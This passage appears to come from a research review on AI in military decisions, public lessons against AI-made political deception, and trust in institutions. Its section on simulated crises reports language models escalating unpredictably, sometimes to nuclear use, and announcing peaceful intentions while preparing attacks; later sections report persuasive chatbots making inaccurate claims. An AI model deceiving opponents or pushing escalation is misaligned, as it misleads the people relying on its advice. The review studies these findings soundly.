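A course could therefore reduce automation bias and still leave officers making more mistakes overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. Before the course, officers accept 18 of the 100 wrong ones and reject 90 of the right ones, making 108 errors. After it, they accept 8 wrong ones but reject 108 right ones, making 116 errors. Commanders might still prefer the second result for air strikes on houses, where accepting a wrong recommendation can kill a family, but not for a ship's missile defences,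 where rejecting a right one could let a missile through.

The US Army officer Paul Lushenko has studied what makes soldiers willing to trust AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on AI for strategic decisions, which he ran in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. In an earlier article, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. How far they trusted it depended on the machine's specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how well it was regulated. His research with Robert Sparrow on cadets had similar findings. Kahn and colleagues summarise such studies as showing that participants trust AI in theory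 but hold conservative views on how to use and oversee it.

These are stated attitudes, and an officer who says she would trust only a well-supervised system may still accept whatever the system recommends. But they suggest a link between norms and training. If officers trust AI more when rules govern it, a norm that requires testing and oversight could make them more willing to use it. This would be useful if the testing were thorough, but it would encourage automation bias if the testing were only a formality.

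### What simulated crises could teach users

Officers who ask a language model for advice in a crisis need to know how such models tend to go wrong. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, each simulated state chose daily from 27 actions over two weeks. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all the models escalated at first and none later de-escalated. Their escalation followed no predictable pattern and sometimes reached nuclear use. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was presented.

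Both experiments used models that are now old, but Payne tested three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two sides acted simultaneously. Occasionally the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told this was an accident.

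The models sometimes announced peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model gave way or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but happened, and Payne found that the nuclear taboo did not restrain the models.

Deadlines changed the results. Judging from Payne's percentages, Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one. These are few games, but Payne also describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games and became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. An officer who had tried that model in a planning exercise without a deadline would have learned little about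 the advice it might give under one.

Games like these may exaggerate the danger. Every match ended with a winner, which could make a model more likely to fight, and no human had to approve the model's actions. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about how people reason. The games are better for showing users what to check, such as whether a model's advice changes with a deadline, than for predicting how a crisis would end.

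Elbaum and Panter tested ways to make a small language model, Mistral-7B, escalate less in a version of Rivera and colleagues' game. They ran each setting ten times and scored how far the simulated states escalated. The average score was 6.37 with the original instructions. Adding about 50 words summarising research on escalation lowered it by 8%, and telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting lowered it by 57%. Reducing the randomness of the model's output to almost nothing lowered it by 48%.

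These changes take little effort and no technical skill, so Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, because they tested one model in one scenario and did not measure whether the simulated states achieved their other goals. A model that always recommended doing nothing would therefore get an excellent score, even though its advice would be useless to a country under attack.

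The remedy was also an instruction to a machine, and Elbaum and Panter did not test whether officers could learn to write such instructions or would remember to use them in an emergency. They did not test an international norm either. States could agree to put de-escalation instructions in every system that advises on a crisis, but compliance would be as hard to verify as it is for other rules about software.

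People can make similar mistakes without an AI adviser. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, studied human players on the brink of a simulated nuclear war. They received a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider recalls that players were told the weapon's effects were uncertain, but many ignored this because they badly wanted a way out of the crisis. Players with little nuclear expertise were more likely to use the weapon and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

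Schneider concludes that armed forces should teach decision-makers about the limits of AI and train users to question it. Teaching them about its limits may not be enough, since the players in her own game had been told about the uncertainty and disregarded it. Expertise in nuclear strategy may have protected people better than a warning about the technology did, although she did not assign expertise at random either.

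### When orders outweigh judgement

None of these experiments randomly assigned officers to receive training or go without it. A trial could teach a randomly chosen half of a class to check a system's advice, then test everyone months later with both correct and incorrect recommendations. Even if the training clearly worked, the most important limitation would be that officers do not decide alone how to use a system. Their orders, procedures and workload may matter more than their judgement.

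Horowitz and Kahn trace the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. A more sceptical operator would have had to go against the unit's normal practice, and with very little time. When written procedures call for too much trust in software, the senior officers who wrote them are at fault, and training the operator would not correct the problem.

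A heavy workload can also cancel out the benefits of good training. The share of wrong recommendations an officer catches is the share she has time to check multiplied by her chance of spotting an error when she checks. Suppose a well-trained officer can check one recommendation in ten and spots 90% of the errors in those she checks. She catches 9% of all errors, while an untrained officer who can check six in ten and spots half the errors in them catches 30%. A system like Maven saves time, which commanders can use for more checking or for more strikes.

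Software may also narrow an officer's options before the officer sees them. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left and an AI that highlights a single building. The commander can accept or reject that target, but may never learn which other options the system filtered out. Every experiment described here gave people a specific piece of advice to judge, so none tested whether training would help someone notice a missing option.

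Even perfect judgement about each target would not limit how many targets an army attacks. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds fifty a day. Armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every lawful target, and he fears that AI will remove this limit. His argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without AI. If he is right, AI could make a war far more destructive even if officers approved only lawful targets.

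Kahn and colleagues suggest testing how procedures affect teams in a laboratory. Researchers could, for example, order some teams to justify every rejection of the software's advice and others to justify every acceptance, and give both groups the same training and the same queue of targets. If the orders changed the error rate more than a training course did, armed forces would have reason to start with the commanders who write the procedures.

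## Experiments on teaching the public to recognise AI-made political deception

No one can order voters to take a course the way an army can order its officers to, so most attempts to teach the public about deception are short enough to fit into an advertisement or a social media feed. Researchers have tested many of them in randomised trials, but they have not yet tested officer training this way. Most of the trials used false headlines written by people, and only a few used AI-made pictures or video.

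The slowest method is a media-literacy course, in which pupils meet several times with a teacher, practise checking claims, and discuss what they should share. Short tips reduce this to a few rules, such as distrusting headlines that sound unbelievable, so that readers can judge a story without researching it.

Prebunking usually combines a warning with a weakened example of the false claim or technique and an explanation of the trick. Some prebunking uses short videos. In the online game Bad News, players learn six common techniques by spreading misinformation on an imitation social network.

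Practice in spotting deepfakes teaches people to look for visible errors. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, explain that people usually judge an image by whether it feels real. They cite an experiment in which only 2% of participants searched images systematically, for example by zooming in, without being told to. Labels require the least effort from the public, because a platform or publisher marks the item as false or AI-made.

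### Better judgement or more doubt

Suppose that before a lesson people believe 60% of true items and 40% of false ones. The table shows two possible results of the lesson, with invented numbers.

| | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After lesson A | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| After lesson B | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

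A trial that asked only about false items would rate the lessons equally, although lesson B has only made people more sceptical.

Whether lesson B does more good than harm depends on how common false items are. If a person sees 1,000 items and 20 are false, either lesson prevents 3 false beliefs (15% of 20), but lesson B also prevents 147 true ones (15% of 980). Lesson B would be worthwhile only if a false belief did at least 49 times as much harm as a missing true one. That might be the case for a forged declaration of war, but it is very unlikely for an ordinary campaign claim.

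Discernment, the gap between belief in true and false items, can also rise when people have only become more sceptical. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Suppose people believe any item that seems convincing enough, and this leads them to believe 95% of true items and 50% of false ones. If a lesson raises their threshold by half a standard deviation, and the convincingness of items follows a bell curve, they will believe about 87% of true items and 31% of false ones. Discernment rises from 45 to 56 points, although they are no better at telling the two apart. Most true items were already well above the threshold, so raising it mainly reduced belief in false ones.

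### Tips and school lessons

*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known trial of tips for spotting false news. It tested the tips that Facebook had shown to users in 14 countries in 2017. In a nationally representative American sample, 32% of people who were not shown the tips rated a false headline as accurate, compared with 24% of those who were. Belief in mainstream headlines also fell, from 57% to 55%. Discernment, the gap between belief in mainstream headlines and belief in false ones, therefore rose from 25 to 31 percentage points.

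About three weeks later, discernment was 28 points with the tips and 26 without. The tips did not measurably change which news sites people visited.

This looks more like lesson A than lesson B, but the two-point fall in belief in mainstream news is still a serious drawback when falsehoods are rare. If 20 of 1,000 items were false, the tips would prevent one or two false beliefs but also about twenty true ones.

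In India, an online sample of highly educated people improved by about 17%, but the gain had disappeared by the second survey. Guess and colleagues found no effect in a face-to-face survey in a largely rural area in the north. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* reports a trial with 1,224 participants during India's 2019 election, in which an hour of in-person training had little effect on average. According to a summary by PoliSciData, such training may even backfire among partisans when the false stories favour their party.

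A much longer course did better. For *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues worked with a state government agency in Bihar, India's poorest state, and recruited about 13,600 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. In half the villages, pupils took four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. The classes covered biased thinking, checking sources, and how to talk to a relative who shares a false story. Pupils in the other villages took English classes, so both groups spent similar time with a teacher and classmates.

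The lessons used only health examples, such as the claim that cow urine cures COVID-19. Soon after the course, the pupils' discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher than that of the English classes. Four months later, the researchers telephoned 2,059 pupils and found a difference of 0.26. The difference was 0.31 for political stories that had spread during the 2024 election, which the course had never mentioned. Parents' discernment had improved too, at least on health claims.

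The course made pupils slightly more sceptical of true statements at first. Nearly everyone had believed those statements beforehand, so some of the measured gain could have come from extra doubt. But after four months the researchers could no longer detect any drop in belief in true statements, while the effect on false ones remained, which suggests that the pupils had learned something more than general doubt.

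Differences between the teachers may explain part of the result, because Amar and colleagues hired them separately for the two courses. In two tests of behaviour, pupils who had taken the course were no more likely overall to choose a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine, or to volunteer to correct rumours in their community, though boys became more willing to take such steps.

The researchers estimate that the course cost $4.84 per pupil, and would cost less than $1 if it used existing teachers and materials. But few adults could be required to attend such a course, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that politicians who benefit from falsehoods may not want it in schools. Only about one pupil in nine owned a phone, and the trial did not test deepfakes. The trial is the best evidence that teaching can have lasting effects, but it is weaker evidence about AI-made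 deception.

### Prebunking videos and games

Videos can reach adults more cheaply. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports six online experiments with about 6,500 participants. The researchers made five 90-second videos, each about one manipulation technique: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating or personal attacks. Participants watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented posts.

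The videos improved people's ability to recognise the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved people's ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones by less, 0.10 to 0.44 standard deviations, and two of the five had no significant effect on which posts people would share.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day of showing a video, they asked some viewers to name the technique used in a single headline, and compared 11,432 answers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video. The viewers did better, but the difference was just below the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. If half of the comparison group had answered correctly, the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points.

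Naming a manipulation technique when asked is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether lessons about emotional manipulation carried over to a feed, and found limited benefits. An earlier British experiment, *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), had more encouraging results. It showed 2,430 people real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Both prebunking and tags marking posts as false reduced engagement with the misinformation, and prebunking worked better.

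*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how long the effects of prebunking last in five experiments with 11,759 people. The table gives these effects in standard deviations. The experiments used different tests for the three formats, so the rate of decay is more informative than the differences between rows.

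| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | Not measured in this experiment | 0.23 |

The paper is inconsistent about how long the videos' effects last. They last a month according to its abstract and the last row, but lose significance within two weeks according to its discussion.

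People who remembered more of a lesson were more resistant to misinformation later. A second video that repeated how to spot emotional language raised the effect at 29 days to 0.44, while a video that only reminded people of the threat did little. These results suggest that an election office could follow the first lesson with a reminder a week or two later that repeats the instructions. A warning about a particular forgery would be best given shortly before people were likely to see it, though that time may be hard to predict.

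### Do these programmes mainly spread doubt?

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) compared fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with a control group, using 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, nearly all the interventions reduced belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were in similar directions but not significant. The researchers also tested versions designed to avoid reducing belief in true claims, such as tips about biased reporting instead of fake news, but these did no better.

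In the American follow-up a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared. Most of the interventions did not change trust in institutions. In an *Author Correction*, the researchers declared funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, as a competing interest.

The Bad News game has received similar criticism. The psychologists Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from five prebunking experiments using signal detection methods. They found that the lessons made people answer "false" more often without making them better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes this reanalysis and reports the same pattern in new data. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) found no evidence that the game helped people distinguish true from false Indian headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had made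 the original criticism, so the new data in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* are the more independent check.

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online experiments in which general warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated political videos, but did make them more likely to think that real ones were fake. Such warnings may therefore be worse than a lesson that at least reduces belief in falsehoods. They also help politicians who want to dismiss genuine recordings.

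Prebunking also has evidence in its favour. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 review that pooled 42 studies, found that prebunking lowered belief in false items and raised belief in real ones. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that a lesson on accuracy helped people reject false claims that favoured delaying climate action, without meaningfully changing how they judged true statements. The gain was small and came from an exploratory analysis.

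The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, raises the possibility that general scepticism results from how researchers design their studies. This is plausible, because people who take a test full of fakes just after watching a lesson about them may expect more fakes than there are. They might be less suspicious when reading ordinary news.

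Whether more doubt is harmful also depends on how much people doubt already. Amar and colleagues argue that a little more is reasonable in Bihar, where pupils believed nearly everything and established news channels sometimes broadcast fabricated footage. In most places, people seem to doubt too much instead. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which pooled results from 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that they already rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but were slightly more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones.

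That result suggests that many people can recognise false news but lack a reason to do so. But it applies to news that fact-checkers had already proved false, and is weaker evidence about realistic images. Teachers should therefore find out what their audience already believes. A trial that does not report belief in true items cannot show whether a lesson has improved people's judgement.

### Spotting AI-made images

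Geissler and colleagues tested five lessons on 1,200 Americans and analysed the results of 1,112 of them. One group read about common errors in AI-made images, such as merged fingers, impossible shadows and unreadable signs. A second group read the same text with example pictures. The other three lessons were a timed game of finding errors, practice on ten images with feedback, and a text on how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them fake.

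Only the first two lessons significantly improved people's ability to spot fakes.

| | Real images taken for real | Fakes taken for real | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 84% | 39% | 45 points |
| Written description of errors | 83% | 31% | 52 points |
| Description with example pictures | 80% | 26% | 54 points |

People who practised on ten images with feedback but no explanation spotted 60% of the fakes, about the same as people with no lesson, although they reported more confidence. The example pictures worked best, but two weeks later the groups no longer differed significantly.

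The data do not establish the researchers' claim that the lessons preserved trust in real images. Acceptance of real images was four points lower after the lesson with pictures, with a confidence interval from a fall of about nine points to a rise of about one. The lesson may therefore have been harmless, or it may have made people noticeably more suspicious. The test also differed greatly from a normal feed, since two-thirds of the images were fake and participants knew to look for fakes.

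Lessons of this kind will go out of date. Geissler and colleagues made most of their teaching examples with DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023, and as generators improve, they produce fewer errors such as merged fingers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the images people see are fake, and that 60% of fakes have a visible error but only 2% of real photographs appear to have one. An image without an error then has a 29% chance of being fake. If a new generator cuts the share of fakes with errors to 5%, that chance rises to 49%, so normal-looking hands are almost no evidence that an image is real. People who still rely on the old lesson may trust a fake because it has no visible errors.

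Retraining people for each new generator would be expensive, and forgers could avoid any error a campaign had publicised. Advice to check who published an image and look for confirmation elsewhere should stay useful for longer, because it does not depend on how the image looks. But checking takes time, and few people will do it for everything they see. It is also less useful in the first hour of a crisis, when nobody has confirmed anything yet.

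### Labels

Labels would remove the need to train people to recognise AI-made images if the labels were reliable and people acted on them, but neither is assured. According to Geissler and colleagues, many fake images lack watermarks or adequate records of their origin, and detection software is often inaccurate and soon falls behind new generators. If platforms label only some AI-made images, people may assume that the unlabelled ones are real.

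People may remain influenced by material they know is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, despite a warning that it was fake. Some viewers of a forged video of a minister ordering an attack might therefore remain angry at the minister even if the video is labelled as fake.

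A label marking content as AI-made also does not show whether the content is true. In the Republican advertisement, a deepfake of James Talarico recited posts he had really written. A viewer who noticed the small label might have wrongly concluded that he had never written them.

### Persuasion without a fake

AI can also mislead people with written arguments, which lack the visual errors that can reveal a fake image. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about policy proposals. Some participants read that an AI model had written the message, and others that a human expert had. Nearly all of them believed the label, but it did not significantly affect how much the message changed their views.

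In conversation, a model can answer a person's particular objections. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had voters talk to a model that argued for a candidate in the American, Canadian or Polish election. In the American experiment, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were inaccurate, and models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

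*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Models were more persuasive when they packed their answers with information. Additional training for persuasion increased their effect by up to 51%, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Over a third of the effect remained after a month, which compares well with how much people retained from many of the lessons described above.

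Fact-checking would help with the inaccurate claims but not with a selective argument made of true claims. For example, a chatbot could tell voters that crime in a city rose by 10% last year and leave out that it had halved over the previous decade. Believing the 10% figure would count as a success on a discernment test. None of the five prebunking videos covered selective evidence either. A lesson could cover it, but would have to teach people to ask what an argument omits, which requires some knowledge of the subject.

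These experiments may overstate the danger outside the laboratory, because researchers paid people to read the messages or hold the conversations. A campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot, and its opponents could use one too. AI persuasion can also correct falsehoods. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

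### From beliefs to violence

The trials of tips, lessons and prebunking mainly measured beliefs, recognition of techniques, confidence, and willingness to share. Hoes and colleagues also measured trust in institutions, and Guess and colleagues tracked some participants' visits to news sites. In Bihar, the first class discussed how misinformation can lead to violence, but none of the seven groups of outcomes measured afterwards covered hostility towards another group or support for using force. The experiments on AI persuasion measured support for candidates and policies.

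The nearest evidence comes from research on extremist propaganda. In *Vaccinating Against Hate* (2022), Kurt Braddock warned some participants about such propaganda before they read it. The warning made them resent the attempt to persuade them, and those who resented it more were less willing to support the extremist group. Willingness to support such a group is closer to political violence than a headline rating is, but it is still a stated intention, and the propaganda was not AI-made.

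Average beliefs may also predict violence poorly, because violence usually involves few people. Suppose a forged video claims that one community has attacked another, and a lesson cuts the share of a town's 10,000 residents who believe it from 40% to 30%. That would be a better result than most of these trials achieved, but 3,000 people would still believe the video, and a mob might need only fifty. Those fifty may be the people least likely to have taken the lesson, or they may want a pretext and not care whether the video is real. The lesson could still help if it made neighbours less likely to forward the video or more willing to challenge those who did. In Bihar, pupils said they had become less likely to share a friend's misinformation, but they remained reluctant to correct the friend.

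## Trust in institutions during elections and armed crises

An army, an election office or a newspaper can reach more people with a correction than a friend can, but the correction helps only if people believe it. When video was hard to forge, a recording could settle an argument no matter who supplied it. Now that almost anyone can make a convincing fake, viewers who cannot check a video themselves must rely on whoever vouches for it.

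Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 60% chance that a video of soldiers shooting prisoners is genuine, and the army then says it is fake. She assumes the army would always deny a fake. Let d be the chance, in her view, that it would also deny a genuine video. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, her new estimate that the video is genuine is

0.6d / (0.6d + 0.4).

Her estimate falls to 13% if d is 0.1 and to 43% if d is 0.5. If she thinks the army would deny anything (d = 1), her estimate stays at 60%, even if the denial is true and comes within minutes.

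The same formula explains the liar's dividend. A minister who took a bribe can call the recording a fake, and voters who think he rarely lies will believe him. He also benefits if fakes are common, because voters then start with more doubt. If they start at 30% instead of 60%, a denial with d = 0.5 lowers their estimate that the recording is genuine to 18%.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The viewer's estimate of d reflects how much she trusts the army, but how often the army actually denies genuine videos depends on how trustworthy it is. Her estimate can be too high or too low. For example, an honest election office cannot calm voters who think it would lie, and an army that usually lies can convince people that a true report is false if they think it seldom lies.

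Blind trust in government claims has helped to start wars. In August 1964 the US government announced that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers twice in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack almost certainly never happened. Because nearly everyone believed the government's account, Congress authorised military action within days, with only two senators voting against it.

Scimex's *When leaders frame aggression in conflicts as defence, ChatGPT and the public* summarises research on 261 manifestos from real conflicts, in which leaders frequently misrepresented their attacks as defence. The researchers showed manifestos to two groups of 252 and 312 people, who readily believed the false accounts and became more supportive of the leaders. They also questioned ChatGPT 2,162 times and found it easy to fool, so asking a chatbot may not help citizens who doubt their government.

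A government can also lie to confuse people abroad. In 2014 Russia said the unmarked soldiers seizing buildings in Crimea were "local self-defense units". In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare*, the political scientists Julia Morse and Tyler Pratt argue that this denial gave Russia the weeks it needed to take control. They also blame Russian messaging for the 58 abstentions on a UN resolution supporting Ukraine's territorial integrity, though some of those governments had trade or arms deals to protect and might have abstained anyway.

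State media can also spread deepfakes. After gunmen attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, the Russian channel NTV broadcast a deepfake in which Ukraine's top security official seemed to suggest that his country was responsible, according to Reality Defender's *Government Use of Deepfakes*. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it benefits when people worry about deepfakes. Still, telling people to trust official sources is poor general advice, because Russians who followed it would have had a false reason to want revenge on Ukraine.

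Democracies have also considered using deepfakes. A paper on The Republic of Agora (2024), a website that reposts policy research, works through five hypothetical cases with the help of six experts, including a retired American general and a retired intelligence chief. It examines what a government agency should consider before using a deepfake and who should approve it. If citizens or rivals learned that a government had faked a video, they would be less likely to believe its denial of a forgery in the next crisis.

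### What deepfakes do to trust in news

The best-known experiment on deepfakes and trust found that deepfakes left people unsure more often than they deceived them. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 British people one of three versions of a real viral deepfake in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump. Two versions, lasting 4 and 26 seconds, did not reveal that the video was fake. The third was the full video, which shows the comedian Jordan Peele beside the fake Obama, voicing him. The researchers then asked participants whether Obama had ever called Trump by that insult.

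About 15% of people who saw the shortest clip said yes, as did 16% of those who saw the longer clip and 17% of those who saw the full video, which revealed the trick. The two deceptive clips therefore fooled no more people than the full video did. But 35% of people who saw the shortest clip and 37% of those who saw the longer one said they did not know, compared with 28% of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media.

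In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick describe a possible spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynical people become careless about what they share. Their experiment weakly supports only the first step. It measured trust in news on social media, not in all news. The deceptive versions of the video lowered trust by an estimated 0.015 points on a four-point scale by making viewers uncertain, and had no measurable direct effect on trust. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that saw no video. "I don't know" was a reasonable answer too, since Obama might have used the insult in the video in private.

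Fake videos do more obvious damage to the people in them. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos of sex, corruption or prejudice scandals hurt politicians' reputations, but text-only fakes did not. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the harm. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* reports that American and Dutch viewers who rightly suspected that videos of Nancy Pelosi and a Dutch politician were fake still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The damage was greatest among people who had supported the politicians, and it did not spread to viewers' broader political beliefs.

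### When liars benefit

Politicians and companies already dismiss genuine recordings. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* notes that Tesla's lawyers argued a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars because the recordings could be deepfakes.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested how well such claims work in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim that the story was misleading or the video was a deepfake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. The table shows how many standard deviations each version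 raised support for the politician, compared with no response.

| Politician's claim | Scandal reported in text | Scandal shown on video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.17 | No significant effect |
| Opponents are behind this | 0.21 | None in 2021, 0.14 in 2022 |

The effects are large for a single statement when the scandal is reported in text. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. But false claims mostly failed against video, except in the experiment in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. Partisan feeling may have been unusually strong then, and more people had heard of deepfakes.

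A politician who denies a true story may benefit from the denial itself rather than from the word "deepfake". Schiff and colleagues found that a claim of misinformation worked better than an apology but was only "at least as effective" as a simple denial. Politicians were denying true stories long before AI. New technology might make a denial sound more plausible, but these experiments mostly show that denying a written story helps the politician. In one of them, a fact-check removed the benefit.

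It is also unclear why the claims work. Only the last experiment asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, and the share who believed so fell from 44% to about 36%. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no significant change in belief. The claims did not lower trust in the media, but trust was already low, with only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no claim trusting the media.

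A newer experiment did find that politicians can benefit from calling a real video fake. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.0 for those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think the clip was manipulated.

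But an apology for being drunk confirms that the politician was drunk, so any denial looks good by comparison. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, the belief that the clip was fake accounts for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. An experiment that included silence and a plain denial would show how much calling the clip a "deepfake" adds now that AI video is more convincing than in 2022.

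In a war or a power struggle, people may reject genuine footage without any politician telling them to. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes this in Sudan's civil war and attributes it largely to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by what they want to be true. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped bring on a failed military coup in 2019. The government had first blamed his long absence on fatigue when he had actually had a stroke, which gave people reason to doubt what it released next.

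### Telling voters how elections work

Election offices can build trust before a fake appears by explaining how they protect the vote. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with corrections from unexpected sources, such as Republican judges who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in 2020. The official messages, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Brazil's electoral court, warned people about false rumours and then described safeguards, such as the checks on postal ballots. A control group read unrelated articles.

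The American experiment involved 3,772 people just before the 2022 midterm elections. The Brazilian one involved 2,949 people in February 2023, weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress.

| Share who agreed | Unrelated articles | Statements by the loser's allies | Official facts and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden rightfully won in 2020 (all Americans) | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
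| Biden rightfully won in 2020 (Republicans) | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Confident in Brazil's 2022 election (all Brazilians) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Confident in Brazil's 2022 election (warmest towards Bolsonaro) | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

People more inclined to believe in fraud often changed their minds the most. This is encouraging because they are also the most likely to join an attempt to overturn a result, but most of them still rejected the result. In follow-up surveys in December 2022 and January 2023, the official facts still reduced some beliefs about fraud in the United States, while nearly all the effects of the allies' statements had become too small to detect.

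In a third experiment, in January 2023, the facts worked better without the warning. Belief in false statements about elections fell from 19.5% to 10.6% with facts alone and to 12.3% when a warning came first. Among Republicans, it fell from 41.3% to 19.7% with facts alone and to 24.4% with the warning. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Notre Dame's *'Prebunking' false election claims may boost trust in elections* that in a polarised setting, people can become more sceptical of the message itself when they hear that someone may mislead them. The warnings about deepfakes that led people to doubt real videos may have failed for a similar reason.

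Confidence in the vote barely changed in that third experiment, partly because it was already about 85%. Voters can evidently learn that a rumour is false without gaining much trust in elections. Participants in all three experiments had to read five short articles and answer questions about them, which an election office cannot make voters do. The rumours were ordinary written claims, so the results are little evidence of how voters would respond to a convincing video of someone destroying ballots.

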